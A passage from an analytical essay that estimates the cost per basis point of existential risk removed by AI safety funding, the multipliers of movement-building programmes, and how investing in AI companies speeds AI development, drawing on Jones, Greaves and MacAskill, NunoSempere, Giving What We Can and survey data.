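Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is how effective the spending is. As spending grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the risk approaches (1 − φ)δ₀.

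Jones sets α by assuming how much risk a full year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1 percent, money can remove up to half of it, and spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable part. The risk therefore falls by 25 basis points, from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, as Jones shows in slides from August 2025. With American GDP at about $29 trillion, that is about $1.2 trillion per basis point.

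In the paper's baseline, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Over ten million simulations with varied inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, though it is zero in a third of the simulations.

These results conflict with the paper's value of life. With GDP per head at $85,000, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. At $10 million per life, a 0.33-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death is worth only $33,000. The error seems to be in the units of time, because the model counts the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, even the first dollar spent in the baseline returns about 40 cents.

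Higher risk estimates make some spending worthwhile. If the risk is 5 percent, the lower of the survey medians Jones cites, and spending is as effective as in the baseline, the first dollar returns about two dollars. In the slides, Jones calls $100 billion, a third of one percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. At $10 million per life, removing a basis point of risk is worth around $330 billion to Americans alone, so $100 billion is worth spending if it removes at least 0.3 basis points. Under Jones's baseline function, it would remove only 0.12. At Greaves and MacAskill's $10 billion per basis point, it would remove ten if returns didn't diminish.

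### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

The $330 billion figure is the value of a basis point, which people often confuse with its cost. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) illustrates the difference with headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 or more to someone whose work depends on them, but nobody should pay that when excellent ones sell for under $500. Likewise, a funder who would pay $20 billion for a basis point should still look for one at $100 million.

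Many of the prices that funders and forecasters have named are values or funding limits. NunoSempere, whose post is an older piece of work published in July 2026, collected several:

- Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. NunoSempere takes this to be the price at which risk reduction would still beat well-established global development work.
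- A forum user called Khorton gave $3.5 billion, based on the cost of saving the lives of people alive today.
- Another user, Linch, gave roughly $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the grants then available.
- Default settings in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities have $8 to $20 billion buying a 0.6 percent reduction in existential risk. NunoSempere converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. But if the reduction is in percentage points, 0.6 is 60 basis points, and the price is $133 to $333 million.

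Khorton's price is a useful benchmark. A basis point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 800,000 lives in a population of eight billion. Responding to Jones's paper, a commenter under Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), put the cost of saving a life through charity at around $5,000. At that price, charities could save 800,000 lives for $4 billion. Existential-risk work that costs more than this per basis point can easily pass a government's cost-benefit test and still cost more per present life saved than the best charities. For example, Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that their measures would avert about 500,000 deaths for $8 billion, or $16,000 per life.

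NunoSempere also estimated a cost from the record of AI safety research. The estimate is based on a community of 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year over an average of three to seven years so far, and on a guess that together they have lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. The resulting cost is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed, with a median of $26.7 million.

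The mean cost per basis point in the same model is about $94 billion, because the researchers achieved almost nothing in a few simulations. A donor who cares about expected value should instead average the risk removed per dollar, where a failure counts as roughly zero. That average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7 million per basis point. The same beliefs about AI safety research yield $7 million, $27 million or $94 billion, depending on how one averages the results.

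### Average work and the next dollar

NunoSempere's model estimates the average value of past work, but a donor needs to know the value of additional work. NunoSempere thinks funding MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, is probably at least as cost-effective as the community's average because MATS selects talented people. Even so, as more money arrives, funders have to move on to weaker projects.

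Greaves and MacAskill also expect diminishing returns, because sensible funders support the best projects first and researchers have observed the same pattern in many fields. They consider it much less likely that a small donation achieves less than its proportional share of what a large one would. On their view, $10,000 removes at least about a hundred-thousandth as much risk as $1 billion would.

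How quickly the price of removing risk rises with spending depends on the assumed curve. In Jones's baseline, the first basis point costs about $0.8 trillion to remove, and the last one in the recommended programme costs $2.5 trillion. But the price rises by only about a quarter of one percent over the first $100 billion, so Jones's function has practically constant returns for any sum a philanthropist could spend.

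On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. Suppose that raising the total from $1 billion to $2 billion removes five basis points of risk, at a cost of $200 million per basis point. Raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion would also remove five basis points, but at $2 billion per basis point.

Jones's method also makes the first reductions in risk look expensive. Under the most favourable inputs in the main simulations, the risk is 2 percent, all of it is removable in principle, and spending a year's GDP would remove 99 percent of it. Removing the first basis point of risk still costs about $31 billion. A guess about the effect of spending a year's GDP is a poor guide to the effect of the first billion dollars, because that money can go to the few people and projects best suited to the problem.

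Returns to AI safety spending have probably not diminished much yet. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. Impatient_Longtermist put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, so the $1 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate would pay for almost ten years at that rate. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that their conclusions would carry over to a world that spent heavily on these problems, and they aren't sure strong longtermism would hold if 10 percent of global GDP already went to the best long-term projects.

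### Why the estimates differ so much

The table puts the cost estimates on one scale and leaves out the figures that are only values or funding limits.

| Estimate | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| AI safety research so far, from its average effectiveness (NunoSempere) | $7 million |
| The same research, median cost (NunoSempere) | $27 million |
| $1 billion for AI safety, with a 5 percent risk (adapted from Greaves and MacAskill) | $200 million |
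| Measures against several catastrophes, best guess (Shulman and Thornley) | $8 billion |
| $1 billion for AI safety, with a 0.1 percent risk (Greaves and MacAskill) | $10 billion |
| Measures against several catastrophes, cautious estimate (Shulman and Thornley) | $40 billion |
| A year's American GDP spent on AI risk (Jones) | $1.2 trillion |
| The asteroid survey up to 2012 (Greaves and MacAskill) | $20 trillion |
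| Stronger healthcare systems (Greaves and MacAskill) | $55 trillion |
| The search for the remaining large asteroids (Greaves and MacAskill) | $36,000 trillion |

The costs span almost ten orders of magnitude, mostly because the dangers differ in size. Large asteroids now pose so little risk that even a perfect defence against them would remove almost no existential risk. A donor who can choose between causes has no reason to pay the prices at the bottom of the table, so those prices hardly affect the comparison with AI investment.

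Estimates for AI alone still span five orders of magnitude. Part of the gap comes from the assumed level of risk, since raising it from 0.1 to 5 percent makes the work 50 times more cost-effective. Assumptions about how much the work reduces risk matter at least as much. In NunoSempere's model, the guess for how much risk the community has removed varies by a factor of 200. The community's size varies by a factor of 33, while pay and career length each vary by a factor of little more than two. Better accounts from the organisations involved would therefore do little to narrow the range.

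### Judgment in place of measurement

Nobody has measured how much this work on AI lowers the probability of catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety. Shulman and Thornley support their estimate by imagining a vast number of worlds that match the available evidence about ours. They claim that their measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. They find this plausible but concede that a full defence would take more detail than their chapter allows. NunoSempere arrived at the upper limit of 2 percentage points by deciding that 50, 20, 10 and 5 were all too high.

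Experiments can't measure how much existential risk a dollar removes, because there is only one world to observe. NunoSempere suggests testing intermediate results, for example by comparing people whom a research fellowship narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected. That could show whether the fellowship produces more researchers or better papers, but someone would still have to judge how much a paper lowers the risk.

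One reply is that the estimates can be badly wrong and still be useful. Shulman and Thornley's best guess could be eight times too high and their measures would still pass the test at the lowest value of life. NunoSempere proposes limits on what a funder should pay per basis point of existential risk removed. The lower limit is about $5.4 million, which comes from dividing the money available for existential-risk work ($3 billion to $15 billion) by a total risk of 7 to 30 percent. A funder should eagerly take anything cheaper. The upper limit is about $3 billion, based on a scenario in which up to 100 million people work for as long as 50 years to eliminate a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain. A higher cost suggests gross inefficiency.

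But these are rules for funders, and they don't limit what the work really costs. A useless project has an infinite cost per basis point. If a project might succeed, though, its cost per expected basis point rises only in inverse proportion to its chance of success. A programme that costs $200 million per basis point if it works, but has only a 10 percent chance of working, costs $2 billion per expected basis point. To raise the $200 million a thousandfold, one would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the programme achieves nothing, which is hard to justify in a field with so little evidence either way.

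This reasoning fails if the work might also increase the risk. Suppose a programme has a probability p of lowering the risk by some amount, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then (2p − 1) times that amount. If a basis point of reduction would cost $200 million when the work is certain to lower the risk, a basis point of expected reduction costs $1 billion at p = 60 percent and $10 billion at 51 percent. At 50 percent, no amount of money buys an expected reduction, and below that, spending increases the expected risk.

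Work meant to reduce AI risk could also increase it. NunoSempere notes that the rationality community, which is closely associated with concern about AI risk, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about AI's power may attract people who want that power. The model of AI safety research includes only the benefits.

Even a small acceleration of AI could cancel the gains from safety work. At $200 million per basis point, $1 billion of safety work removes five basis points of risk. At McAleese's figure of one percentage point of risk per year of acceleration, speeding AI up by 18 days would cancel that reduction. At Gan's 35 points per year, half a day would be enough.

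Greaves and MacAskill consider it overly pessimistic to insist that AI safety funding is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their view is reasonable, but it only establishes that p, the probability of success, is above one half, and the price of reducing risk is very different at 51 percent and at 90 percent. The price also depends on the size of the possible harm. If the harm is half the possible benefit, the programme still has a positive expected effect at p = 50 percent, and the price is four times what it would be if success were certain.

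How much this uncertainty matters also depends on the strength of one's longtermism. As Davidmanheim observed, under strong longtermism the only way to reject a measure meant to reduce risk is to argue that it will increase risk on average. Whether the measure is worth funding then depends on whether it raises or lowers risk, though choosing between two good measures still requires knowing their prices.

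Donors can choose projects that are less likely to backfire. NunoSempere mentions interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, as having little potential for harm, but adds that even this may draw attention to AI's power. AI may also have already attracted so much attention that a little more makes no difference. If so, AI safety work could be worth funding now even if its early years did more harm than good.

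### Three prices for the comparison

The following prices are for a marginal dollar spent on AI safety and assume the work is clearly more likely to help than to harm. The last column assumes that a basis point is worth 0.0001 of the future's value, but the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of the supposed benefits casts doubt on this.

| Price | Cost per basis point | Share of the future per $1 million |
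|---|---|---|
| Low | $7 million | 1.4 × 10^-5 |
| Middle | $200 million | 5 × 10^-7 |
| High | $10 billion | 10^-8 |

The low price is implied by the average effectiveness in NunoSempere's model. It can apply only to unusually good projects, since at that price $7 billion would eliminate a 10 percent risk. The middle price combines Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion achieves with the surveys' median risk of 5 percent. It falls within both Linch's range and the range of corrected figures from Rethink Priorities, though neither is an independent measurement. The high price, $10 billion, is Greaves and MacAskill's conservative estimate. A donor who accepts the middle price but thinks safety work has a 51 percent chance of helping and a 49 percent chance of doing equal harm would also arrive at $10 billion.

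## What a dollar of movement-building multiplies

Movement-building works through the people and donors it brings in, so its value is a multiple of the value of the work they do or fund. If a dollar given directly to AI safety has a share s of the future, a dollar spent on finding researchers or donors has a share of M × s, where M is the multiplier:

M = (n × c × v) / C.

Here n is the number of people or dollars a programme brings in, c is the fraction that would not have come without it, v is the value of each one (in dollars given directly to the work), and C is the programme's cost.

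Suppose a fellowship costs $500,000 and ten of its graduates go into AI safety. Six would have done so anyway, so c is 0.4. If each recruit is worth as much as a $500,000 donation, the multiplier is 10 × 0.4 × 500,000 / 500,000, or 4. At the middle price of $200 million per basis point, a million dollars spent on the fellowship removes 0.02 basis points of risk, compared with 0.005 for a million spent directly on safety work. The ratio would be the same at any price. But if the safety work does expected harm, recruiting people for it multiplies that harm.

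The value of a recruit should be counted net of the good the person would have done otherwise and any salary that other donors will have to pay. In Tomasik's example, a fundraiser can either raise $500 from people who would not have given to charity at all, or raise $600 by drawing donors away from other charities. If the other charities do a fraction u as much good per dollar, the second option is worth 600 × (1 − u), which is less than the first if u exceeds one sixth. Someone who thinks the other charities achieve almost nothing will therefore overrate movement-building that mostly redirects people.

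### Giving What We Can's multiplier

The longest record of such estimates comes from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. An early estimate was that each dollar it spent would bring about $60 to top charities. Tomasik used less optimistic figures for some of the inputs and got about $20, then gave reasons to go lower still. Giving What We Can succeeded, but a donor choosing among new groups can't tell in advance which ones will. An organisation with impressive figures and many supporters will also probably find the money elsewhere, so one more donation may change little. Pledging is also an old idea, and if this version works extremely well, other groups will probably copy it until the returns fall.

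Tomasik thought that a well-run meta-charity, one that raises money or support for other charities, might do several times as much good per dollar as a good charity in the same cause. But he doubted that a marginal dollar would do more than about five times as much. He found very high estimates slightly more plausible in causes that few people work on, such as the far future, because thousands of competent fundraisers haven't already taken the best opportunities there.

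Giving What We Can's own estimates of its multiplier have since fallen. *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation* gave a best guess of 30 and a conservative estimate of 9. The best guess in the *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* was 6. Pledge growth had slowed by about 40 percent and yearly costs had risen about 2.5-fold, and these two changes alone would reduce the multiplier from 30 to about 7.

The value of a pledge also fell, from $22,000 to about $15,000. In the 2020–2022 data, the people who kept giving increased their gifts enough to make up for those who stopped. A reader pointed out that the share of pledgers reporting donations was still falling, by perhaps 5 percent a year in the more recent groups. With newer data and a different method, Giving What We Can found that average donations do decline, and that only about 30 percent of pledgers record any donation five years after pledging. The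 average pledger now gives an estimated $100,000 before retirement, which shrinks to about $15,000 after discounts for later donations, gifts to less effective charities and money people would have given anyway. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* repeated the calculation with other curves for the decline in giving and got similar results.

These are averages, and Giving What We Can expected its marginal multiplier to be considerably lower. *GWWC's giving multiplier*, by an outside group, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), estimates that an extra dollar in 2025 raises about $13 for top global health charities. That is higher than the later average multiplier of 6, but the two calculations treat unreported donations and pledge length differently.

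For a longtermist, adjusting for which causes receive the money matters more than any of these adjustments. In 2020–2022, only slightly more than a tenth of the donations that Giving What We Can recorded went to what it calls creating a better future. Nearly 60 percent went to human well-being, and about a fifth to unknown or multiple causes. If the same split applied to the money it caused people to give, a multiplier of 30 brought roughly three dollars to long-run causes per dollar spent, and a multiplier of 6 would bring roughly 60 cents. The other donations also have some value for a longtermist, but how much depends on their indirect effects.

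### What the movement's leaders thought

Another way to estimate M is to ask people who know both kinds of work. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, surveyed 38 people, mostly senior staff at effective altruist organisations, for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). It repeated the exercise for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), inviting 55 people, of whom 37 took part and 27 answered the question about funds.

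For the 2018 question, respondents said how much money given to each of three other funds would be "equally as valuable for the world" as a $1,000 donation to a fund for building the effective altruism community. The table sets the community fund at 100, and higher numbers mean more value per dollar. The last column also includes the answers of about a dozen effective altruists who worked on animal welfare or global poverty.

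| Fund | 2017 median | 2018 median | 2018, 10th to 90th percentile | 2018 median with added staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-term future | 100 | 167 | 16 to 283 | 100 |
| Animal welfare | 10 | 10 | 3 to 107 | 23 |
| Global development | 5 | 5 | 1 to 63 | 10 |

In 2018, the median leader rated a dollar for the long-term fund at 1.67 times a dollar for the community fund. Other accounts of the survey round this to 1.6 or 2. The ratio would be 1.67 if the median respondent thought $600 for the long-term fund was as good as $1,000 for the community fund. The implied multiplier for the community fund is 0.6, down from 1 the year before, and it returns to 1 with the added staff.

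These multipliers are far below Giving What We Can's. One explanation is diminishing returns. Funders may keep paying for recruitment until the next grant looks no better than direct work, which would bring the marginal multiplier close to one. But 80,000 Hours thought the community and long-term funds had similar scores partly because Nick Beckstead managed both in 2017.

In 2017, individual answers spanned five orders of magnitude, and the 90th percentile was 3,000 times the 10th. Some of that spread came from confusion, since many people answered one of the trickier questions with 1/x when they meant x. 80,000 Hours also warned that many of the 2018 answers were gut reactions.

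The sample wasn't neutral either. The organisers chose whom to invite, and a third of those invited in 2018 didn't respond. Of the 36 respondents whose field is recorded, 25 worked on the long-term future, movement-building or research about the movement's priorities. Giving each organisation a single vote made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for how the organisations were chosen.

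Because the question was about value for the world, people could count a cause's benefits to other causes, as Habryka did. The 20-fold gap between the community and global development funds is therefore weak evidence of how their direct effects compare.

### What a recruit is worth

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked the same leaders how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a job in technical AI safety research. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million.

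This is hard to reconcile with a multiplier of 0.6. If a recruit is worth $2.5 million and a dollar of movement-building is worth only 60 cents of direct work, finding one more recruit must cost about $4.2 million. That seems far too much for recruiting by student groups and fellowships. Part of the gap may come from what respondents thought the money would otherwise do. As 80,000 Hours noted, some may have imagined Open Philanthropy cutting its long-term grants, while others may have imagined it cutting its least valuable spending decades later. Respondents who imagined the second case would put a higher dollar value on a recruit, because the money would otherwise have achieved little.

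The valuations were still high six years later. At the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run effective altruist organisations and projects, Rethink Priorities asked 25 people how much money the community would need to receive to value it as much as a new member with the potential of a typical hire. The average was about $2.0 million for a junior hire and $7.3 million for a senior one. On these numbers, a project that brings in one extra junior person a year would justify a budget of $2 million, and one with a 10 percent chance of doing so would justify $200,000.

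Those budgets are the most a funder could spend and still do as well as by funding the work directly. A funder who pays $2 million for a recruit worth $2 million has a multiplier of one. At $200,000 per recruit, the multiplier would be ten. The survey covers v, the value of a recruit, but not the cost of recruiting one.

The valuations are weak evidence. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, several found the questions too hard, and answers about the value of hires typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. The averages can also be far above what a typical hire is worth. In the comments, one participant described feeling rushed and underprepared. The survey team replied that such questions had produced very high numbers for years under different wordings, so if the numbers are misleading, social desirability is a more likely cause than confusion. People who run organisations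 have reasons to say that their staff are very valuable.

The surveys also don't measure c, the fraction of recruits who would not have come anyway. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders how they first got involved, eight mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer, six the website LessWrong and five Giving What We Can, while four said they had worked out some of the ideas on their own. Many had met several of these influences at once or couldn't remember which came first. If any one of three influences would have been enough to recruit someone, removing one changes nothing, so its c is zero. If all three were necessary, c is one for each, and adding up their contributions counts the same person three times.

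More money also lowers the value of the next dollar. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked 20 people how much more good a well-informed donor could do with $1 billion than with $100 million, and the median answer was 4.5 times. By that estimate, the extra $900 million does about 39 percent as much good per dollar as the first $100 million. A movement that attracts very large donors should therefore expect v to fall.

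### Programmes that train researchers

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. The most detailed published models of AI safety field-building, including this one, don't put a dollar value on a recruit. A quality-adjusted research year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Work by better researchers or on more relevant topics counts for more. A research scientist's time counts for ten times as much as a PhD student's and a tenth as much as a professor's.

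The models' benchmark for field-building is paying a talented scientist $500,000 for a year of work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system. The scientist is ten times as able as average and the topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the year counts as 84 research years. Dividing each programme's result by the scientist's gives a multiplier in the sense of M.

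| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9 million | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 140 | 0.8 |
| Scientist funded directly | $500,000 | 170 | 1 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 | 2 |
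| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 390 | 2.3 |
| Workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 3,300 | 19 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 29,000 | 170 |

The multipliers range over nearly four orders of magnitude, so a donor would learn very little from an average for "field-building". The Atlas Fellowship scores low partly because the model counts only technical safety research, and the fellowship had broader aims. The Center for AI Safety also had not discussed its inputs with the fellowship's main organisers.

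At the other end, the social event cost about $15 per person. Its score depends on assuming that one evening moves each guest's research very slightly towards safety for years. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of a hypothetical programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers and permanently raises the relevance of their work by a hundredth of a point on its scale. Over 60-year careers, that adds up to 60 research years. Nobody could detect so small a change in one person's research, and without it there would be no benefit. Even if the estimate is right, socials scale badly, so a donor can't spend a million dollars on them at the same return.

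The Center for AI Safety chose not to convert research years into basis points of existential risk because doing so would require strong assumptions. Its unit also gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so it can't be used to judge whether recruiting them is better than recruiting scientists.

### Returns that arrive too late

A high-school student persuaded by an outreach programme today may not do useful research until the mid-2030s. If AI has transformed the world by then, most of the benefit may be lost. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and finds outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable in the 2027 scenario than in the other two.

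The student models are very sensitive to delay. The Center for AI Safety starts with a simple example in which $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist, who would work from year 2 to year 60. That makes 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 research years. But the full model treats research done next year as 20 percent less valuable than research done now. At that rate, the 58 years count as only about 2.9, and the total falls to about 0.6. In the estimates for real programmes, the combination of this discount, changes in productivity and people leaving the field cut the results by a factor of 20 to 70 for student programmes and about 14 for programmes for working researchers.

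The main reason to discount later research is that the field is growing. Research topics often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher can influence many later ones. The Center for AI Safety considers even a 30 percent annual discount plausible. Short AI timelines would also raise the rate. Others think later work is more valuable because the best safety research needs more advanced models to study. At a 20 percent annual discount, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. If research instead gains 20 percent in value each year, one research year today is worth only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now.

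Uncertainty about when AI will arrive would justify a discount much smaller than 20 percent a year, at least on Ord's forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and a median date of 2038, which he repeated in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. If work is worthless unless it produces results before transformative AI arrives, work that does so in five years keeps 80 percent of its value, and work that does so in 2038 keeps half. A 20 percent yearly discount would leave 33 percent after five years and about 7 percent by 2038. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. That forecast would halve the value of work that takes four years, which is close to the effect of a 20 percent yearly discount.

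Ord defends slow projects on the grounds that they can compound. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Expanding into a new area can be worth more than adding another recruit to an old one, because the first people in an area shape what later ones do. But these examples were picked after they had succeeded, so Tomasik's warning about selection applies to them too.

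Forethought puts the effective altruism community's historical growth at 10 to 25 percent a year. Nine years of growth at that rate would multiply its resources by between 2.4 and 7.5. Much of that growth would happen without an additional dollar spent on recruiting, so the multiplier doesn't measure that dollar's return. Tomasik cites Paul Christiano's related point that an investment's high initial returns last only briefly, because once its benefits have spread into the wider world, they grow at the ordinary rate.

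Timelines also affect whether a movement should look for people or for money. If AI research is automated by 2027, Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich, thanks to its investments in AI companies, and unable to spend most of its resources in time. Someone who can start useful work immediately would then be very valuable, while a promise to donate until retirement would be worth little. CEARCH expects a pledger's giving to stay roughly flat for about 30 years, so only about a sixth of the undiscounted money arrives in the first five. If only those five years mattered, the multiplier would fall from 13 to somewhere above 2, which is less than a sixfold drop because later gifts were already discounted in the original estimate.

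*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises student organisers not to give up full-time research to do more organising. It also advises them to find successors, because timelines could be longer than they think and replacing an organiser is much easier than reviving a dead group. Keeping a group alive takes little effort and preserves the option of slow growth.

A reasonable range of multipliers for comparing movement-building with AI investment is from 0.6 (the 2018 survey's figure) to 6 (Giving What We Can's latest average). At the middle price of risk reduction, a million dollars of movement-building is worth a share of the future between 3 × 10^-7 and 3 × 10^-6, if the recruits or donors support work as good as today's and arrive in time. If there is a 50% chance that they arrive too late, both figures halve.

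## How money invested in AI moves its arrival date, its risks and later giving

The effect of a million-dollar investment on AI progress depends on who receives the money. If an investor buys newly issued shares or bonds from a company, the company receives it. If the investor buys existing shares on a stock exchange, the seller receives it, and the company gains only if a higher share price helps it raise or borrow more. Either investment may make a profit, which the investor can later give to AI safety. The good done by the gift may be larger or smaller than the harm done by the investment, so the gift and the investment need separate estimates.

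### New capital

Start-ups have always depended on new capital, while the largest technology companies could build data centres out of their profits. But in 2026 even Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it would sell $80 billion in stock to pay for AI infrastructure, its first offering in 20 years, according to Semafor's *Alphabet to sell $80 billion in stock to fund AI buildout* (2026).

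Alphabet soon increased its capital raise to $84.75 billion. About $30 billion of this was for taxes on shares that employees receive as pay, according to ABC Money's *Alphabet Capital Raise Upsized to $84.75bn* (2026). Alphabet owed those taxes anyway, so raising money for them freed cash for data centres. It also planned to sell $40 billion of the new shares gradually, at the market price. Someone who bought Alphabet stock during that programme couldn't easily tell whether the seller was Alphabet or another investor.

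A dollar invested directly in an AI company may not raise its budget by a dollar. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that investors had asked for more of the underwritten shares than were on offer (Mint, *Google's AI race gets costlier as Alphabet upsizes equity raise*, 2026), so if one buyer had stayed away, another would have taken the shares. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project generally changes little, because other investors will step in. An investor has much more influence by funding a project that nobody expects to be profitable, since it wouldn't happen without that money.

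### How much of a share purchase reaches the company

Trading in existing shares affects a company through its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for providing money. When some investors shun a company, its share price falls until others are willing to buy. The new owners expect a higher return, so fewer of the company's projects are worth funding. Buying shares has the opposite effect.

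Berk and van Binsbergen find that divestment raises shunned companies' cost of capital by only 0.0044 percentage points. In their model, the effect depends on how much money socially conscious investors control (less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth), how many companies they shun (about a quarter), and how closely the returns on shunned companies follow those on the rest. The returns move closely together, so other investors need little persuasion to swap one group for the other. Berk says in Stanford Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that at least 86 percent of investors would have to take part to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

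For an individual investor, though, the effect per dollar matters more than the total effect, which is small partly because the sums are small. As a rough estimate, if a share price equals a steady yearly profit divided by a 5 percent cost of capital, raising the cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points lowers the price by about 0.09 percent. If investors caused that fall by selling 2 percent of the shunned companies' stock, each dollar of sales removed about 4 cents from the companies' market value.

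*Demand Shocks in Equity Markets and Firm Responses* (Broner, Cortina and colleagues, 2026) measures how companies respond to a change in their share price. It uses a reform between 2000 and 2002 in which MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds copy, changed the weights of 2,508 companies in 49 countries. Funds therefore had to buy some stocks and sell others for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. When this raised a company's share price by 1 percent, the company issued new shares worth 0.08 percent of its market value and debt worth 0.15 percent, or about 23 cents of new funding for each dollar of added market value. If a dollar of share purchases adds 4 cents of market value, it therefore brings the company about 1 cent of new funding.

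*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* suggests a much larger effect, estimating that investing a dollar in the stock market raises the market's total value by about $5. Many institutions have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so they are slow to sell when prices rise. Moving a dollar from one company's stock to another's should have a smaller effect, because single stocks are easier to replace than the whole market.

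*Flow-Driven Corporate Finance* (Zhang, 2024) estimates that when a dollar flows into a company's stock, the company issues 1.2 cents of new shares in the same quarter and 24 cents over two years. In separate estimates, a dollar coming in leads to 85 cents of new shares, while a dollar going out leads the company to buy back only half a cent. On this evidence, buying AI stock speeds up a company more than selling the same amount slows it down.

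Broner and colleagues report an even stronger response to the purchases themselves. A predicted inflow of 1 percent was associated with 0.45 percent more equity and 1.21 percent more debt. If all of these are percentages of market value, companies raised $1.66 for every dollar of purchases. The true ratio is lower if the predicted inflows understate what funds bought. The companies spent the money mainly on mergers and acquisitions, which add less to AI progress than building something new.

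A dollar spent on existing shares may give the company anything from one cent to more than a dollar. The worked example below uses 1 cent for the case where investors readily swap one stock for another, and 24 cents for the case where they don't.

### Borrowing to build data centres

In 2026 an investor in an online discussion argued that owning Microsoft or Google stock could now help fund AI. If even the richest companies have to borrow, a higher share price lets them borrow more, and the loans pay for AI. Previously, people worried about AI risk could defend owning the stock because these companies had so much cash that a slightly higher share price wouldn't lead them to build another data centre.

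Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold over $370.7 billion of bonds in 2026 by 4 November, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected bonds to fund 35 percent of such companies' capital spending in 2027, roughly the same as in 2026. The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures cited by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

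In Broner and colleagues' model, lenders let a company borrow up to a fixed fraction of its market value. When investors bid up its shares, the company can therefore take on more debt without issuing many new shares. This would explain why debt rose more than equity after the MSCI reform.

It's less clear that the cost of money limits AI spending today. In September, AI-related borrowers paid about 1.15 percentage points more than the government, compared with 0.78 points for the whole market, according to *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026), a German market report. That 0.37-point gap is more than 80 times the effect that Berk and van Binsbergen calculate for divestment, although their figure is for a company's overall cost of capital and this one is for bonds. Yet the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft grew from over $640 billion in January to between $720 and $740 billion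 in October, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Demand for AI was also rising, so higher borrowing costs may still have held back spending a little. But the only cut to these plans between July and October, $5 billion at Microsoft, came from late deliveries of computing capacity rather than a lack of money.

Lenders may have more power than shareholders. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2024) studies what happened when banks stopped financing coal. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's exposure to these policies reduced its yearly debt issuance by 20 percent, and companies had limited success finding other funding. Owners of coal plants became more likely to close them. The effect was strongest for small companies and those that did little besides coal, so it may not carry over to Microsoft or Alphabet. Investors have also tried to buy more bonds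 from AI companies than the companies were selling.

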